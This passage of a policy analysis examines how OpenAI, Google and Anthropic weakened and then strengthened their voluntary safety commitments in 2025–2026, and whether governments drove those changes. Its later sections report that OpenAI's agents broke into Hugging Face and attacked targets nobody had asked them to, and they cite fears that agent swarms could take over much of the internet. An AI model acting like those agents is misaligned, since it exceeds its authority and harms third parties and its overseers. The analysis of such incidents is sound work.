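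There is some logic to this, because if developer L's model already explains how to make a weapon, S prevents little harm by refusing to explain it. But this also makes the condition about overall risk easy to meet, since a second dangerous model adds little risk once one is available. OpenAI's minimum standard would then depend on its least careful competitor, even though it had promised at Seoul to hold back a model that was too dangerous, whatever its rivals did.

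OpenAI said its reason was change among frontier developers, and it mentioned no government. Other evidence also suggests a competitive motive. The Decoder noted that the update came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. There is no public sign that OpenAI has used the exception, or that any government objected to it.

In the same update, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and said it would deal with the subject through other policies, such as limits on political campaigning. Fortune (2025) reported this alongside what looks like a similar loosening in the EU, a move to make tests for disinformation voluntary instead of compulsory. But the final EU code requires signatories to assess manipulation, a closely related risk, and OpenAI signed it a few months after dropping persuasion from its own framework.

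### Google's late safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a report on its safety tests. According to TIME, it published a model card (a description of a model and how the developer tested it) 22 days later, with only a brief section on safety. Outsiders had no detailed results until 28 April, when Google added a 17-page account of the tests, which found "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking.

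Tulsee Doshi, who runs the Gemini product, said that the release was "experimental" and that Google had already run safety tests. Yet Google had just opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users, saying it wanted to reach more people "asap". If the tests were finished, publishing the results would have taken very little effort, so haste explains the delay in publishing better than the work involved does.

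In August, 60 British parliamentarians from several parties called the release "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" in an open letter that the campaign group PauseAI (2025) published. In a more careful background paper, PauseAI argued that Google had violated only "the spirit" of its promise to assess risks, but had "explicitly violated" its promise to say whether governments took part in testing.

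Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that AISI had tested the model, but it admitted to TIME that AISI had received the model only after the release. At Seoul, companies had promised to test before deployment, using outside evaluators "as appropriate", so Google could argue that it didn't need AISI's help beforehand. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reported that the parliamentarians wanted Google to define deployment as the moment the public can use a model. Under that definition, a company couldn't delay its report by calling a release experimental.

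In early July, about eight weeks before the letter, a member of Parliament asked the British government whether Google had complied. Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025) records the answer from Feryal Clark, a technology minister. She expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements" and welcomed a new safety framework from Google, but did not say whether the company had kept its promise. Britain had helped to broker the commitments, so her silence on this point was lenient. It can't have caused Google's lapse, which happened in March, but it may have led other developers to expect little penalty for a late report.

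Other developers besides Google also delayed or omitted safety reports. By the time of the letter, xAI had published none for Grok 4, released in July, according to TIME. OpenAI took 22 days to publish one for its Deep Research tool. Nolan added that OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1, on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model".

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dates from September 2023. Under it, Anthropic would introduce stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of capability, and it pledged to pause if those safeguards were not adequate. Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause in version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026.

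Anthropic's old pledge was less firm than it sounded, because the company could always revise the policy and had reserved the right to abandon key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. Anthropic said in a later update that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. But every company has that freedom, and outsiders can't hold Anthropic to a pause.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) binds the company less tightly but commits it to disclosing more. The announcement separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also promises a public plan with goals rather than hard commitments, and risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

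It gave three reasons for the change:

- **Unclear thresholds.** Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests did not show that the risk was high either, and laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended.
- **Requirements too hard to meet alone.** The research organisation RAND had concluded that fully protecting model weights against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.
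- **Politics.** Anthropic described "an anti-regulatory political climate".

Anthropic seems to have meant mainly the US federal government. It said progress on safety was lacking "at the federal level", praised the EU, California and New York for starting to require safety frameworks, and did not mention Britain or the Delhi summit held the same month. Its more general statement that policy had shifted towards "competitiveness and economic growth" would also describe Britain or the Paris summit.

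The political climate is a better reason for giving up on industry-wide safeguards than for dropping a promise about Anthropic's own conduct, because a company's pledge to pause is most valuable when no law requires one. Anthropic implies that if a careful company pauses alone, less careful ones will overtake it. If so, governments contributed to its decision by failing to impose binding rules on its competitors, not by offering Anthropic anything for lighter safeguards.

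### Five explanations

The companies' stated reasons are useful evidence, but each company had an interest in blaming rivals or politicians. The table lists what we would expect to find if each explanation were the main one.

| Explanation | Evidence so far | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | OpenAI's clause refers to rivals, and Google was in a hurry | Developers weaken promises soon after a rival's release, especially when they are behind |
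| US policy | Anthropic complained about the federal level | Changes follow federal decisions, and non-American developers keep their promises better |
| Cost | Monitoring takes a lot of computing power | Developers drop expensive safeguards and keep cheap ones |
| Difficulty | Nobody can yet protect model weights against the strongest states | Developers drop only promises that they could not keep under any government |
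| Tone of other governments | British ministers talked about growth and did not criticise Google | Developers do less in countries that relax their policies than in countries that don't |

No explanation fits all three cases. Difficulty fits Anthropic's change well but not Google's late report, which was easy to produce. Cost doesn't explain Google's delay either, though it can matter elsewhere. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring takes about 20% more computing power. A rival that skipped such monitoring could do about 20% more work with the same computers.

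US policy alone doesn't explain the pattern, since Mistral in France and Zhipu in China missed the Seoul deadline. Competition could explain OpenAI's clause and Google's haste, and it is also part of Anthropic's reasoning.

The dates can't show whether other governments influenced developers. Britain's turn to growth and the developers' first two changes all came within a few months of President Trump's return to office in January 2025, and British ministers delayed their AI bill to align with him. The British government and the developers could therefore both have been responding to his administration, without either influencing the other.

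Internal records would be much better evidence, because emails or board papers would show whether a company's managers cited London or Brussels when they decided to cut a test. Comparing Britain with the EU could also help, since only the EU has imposed safety duties. If developers gave the EU's AI Office fuller and earlier reports than they gave AISI, that would suggest that they respond to what each government demands. But developers usually train one model for the whole world, so the comparison would reveal more about disclosure than about safeguards.

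### Developers slow down

In 2026 the leading developers moved the other way. Anthropic had mostly supported transparency rules until June, when Dario Amodei called for mandatory outside testing and a government agency able to block dangerous models. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that he cited the hacking abilities of Mythos Preview as proof that transparency was no longer enough. He aimed the proposal mainly at the US federal government, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

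By 18 August OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks and put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold. It had stopped much of its research involving Astra, its next model, until the work met stricter security standards. It was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company said the break-in was not its only reason for acting, because it was also worried about Astra's own hacking ability.

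On 9 September OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and incident reports. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote that AI which speeds up AI development "demands more than voluntary commitments", according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reported that OpenAI also backed four California bills, some of which it had previously lobbied against.

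Critics close to the White House replied that such rules would protect the leading companies from smaller competitors. OpenAI partly answered this by asking for rules that cover only the few companies with the most powerful models and do not restrict open models. But OpenAI had other reasons to look responsible, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public and journalists had just revealed that its agents' rogue activity was wider than it had disclosed.

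The same month, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers should slow down enough for safety work to catch up. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and that the Hugging Face agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators access like that of their own employees.

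OpenAI later withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its new requirements slow its releases and concluded that developers should train frontier models without live access to the internet.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a possible American law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would include risk assessments, audits and a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors. Under that limit, a powerful new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before working on the next one, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, according to Freedom Bunker's critical blog post *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic also delayed its next model by six weeks, moving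 the start of the main training from November to January.

These measures are voluntary too, and a company can weaken them the way Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause. The blogger thezvi argued in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the promise of employee-like access had already partly failed, because the companies also want to protect their trade secrets.

### Incidents, capabilities or governments

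None of the companies named a government outside the United States as a reason for slowing down. European law may still have had some influence. OpenAI announced its August pauses about two weeks after the European Commission gained the power to fine developers, and its agents had just attacked another business, so it had good reason to look careful. But OpenAI attributed the pauses to its incidents and its models' capabilities, and there is no direct evidence that the Commission asked for them.

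Andy Burnham told MPs on 30 November that he had discussed the pace of AI development with Amodei and with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to IBTimes UK. Amodei published his second essay the same day. But Amodei had already proposed a slowdown and outside evaluators in September, so Burnham may have been following the developers' lead.

Incidents explain much of what OpenAI did, and Amodei cited them in September, but they do not explain why he had already asked for binding tests in June or why Anthropic delayed its next model in November. The models' growing capabilities better explain both. Freedom Bunker reports that no incident triggered the November delay.

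Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes President Trump's rejection of the proposed slowdown in September. OpenAI and Anthropic still went ahead with their own measures, so they evidently do not just follow Washington. That makes it less likely that the milder shift in Britain or the EU caused the earlier loosening of safeguards, though the companies may have taken these measures to get ahead of laws they expected Congress or the states to pass.

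### The four questions

The developers' language emphasized flexibility in 2025 and binding rules in 2026. These changes did not alter their legal duties outside the United States, because the developers had weakened or strengthened only their own promises. The changes also did little to help other governments check the developers. The embedded evaluators work inside the companies by invitation, and what they can tell a foreign regulator depends on the terms of their access.

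Google probably benefited in 2025 from releasing a model a month before publishing its test results, and the British government took no action. It may have benefited again in late 2026. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic had paused new frontier releases by the end of that month. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Faster releases don't prove that Google's safeguards were weaker, and AISI was evaluating at least one of those models. But if a less careful developer does overtake one that pauses, customers and investors will reward it, rather than governments.
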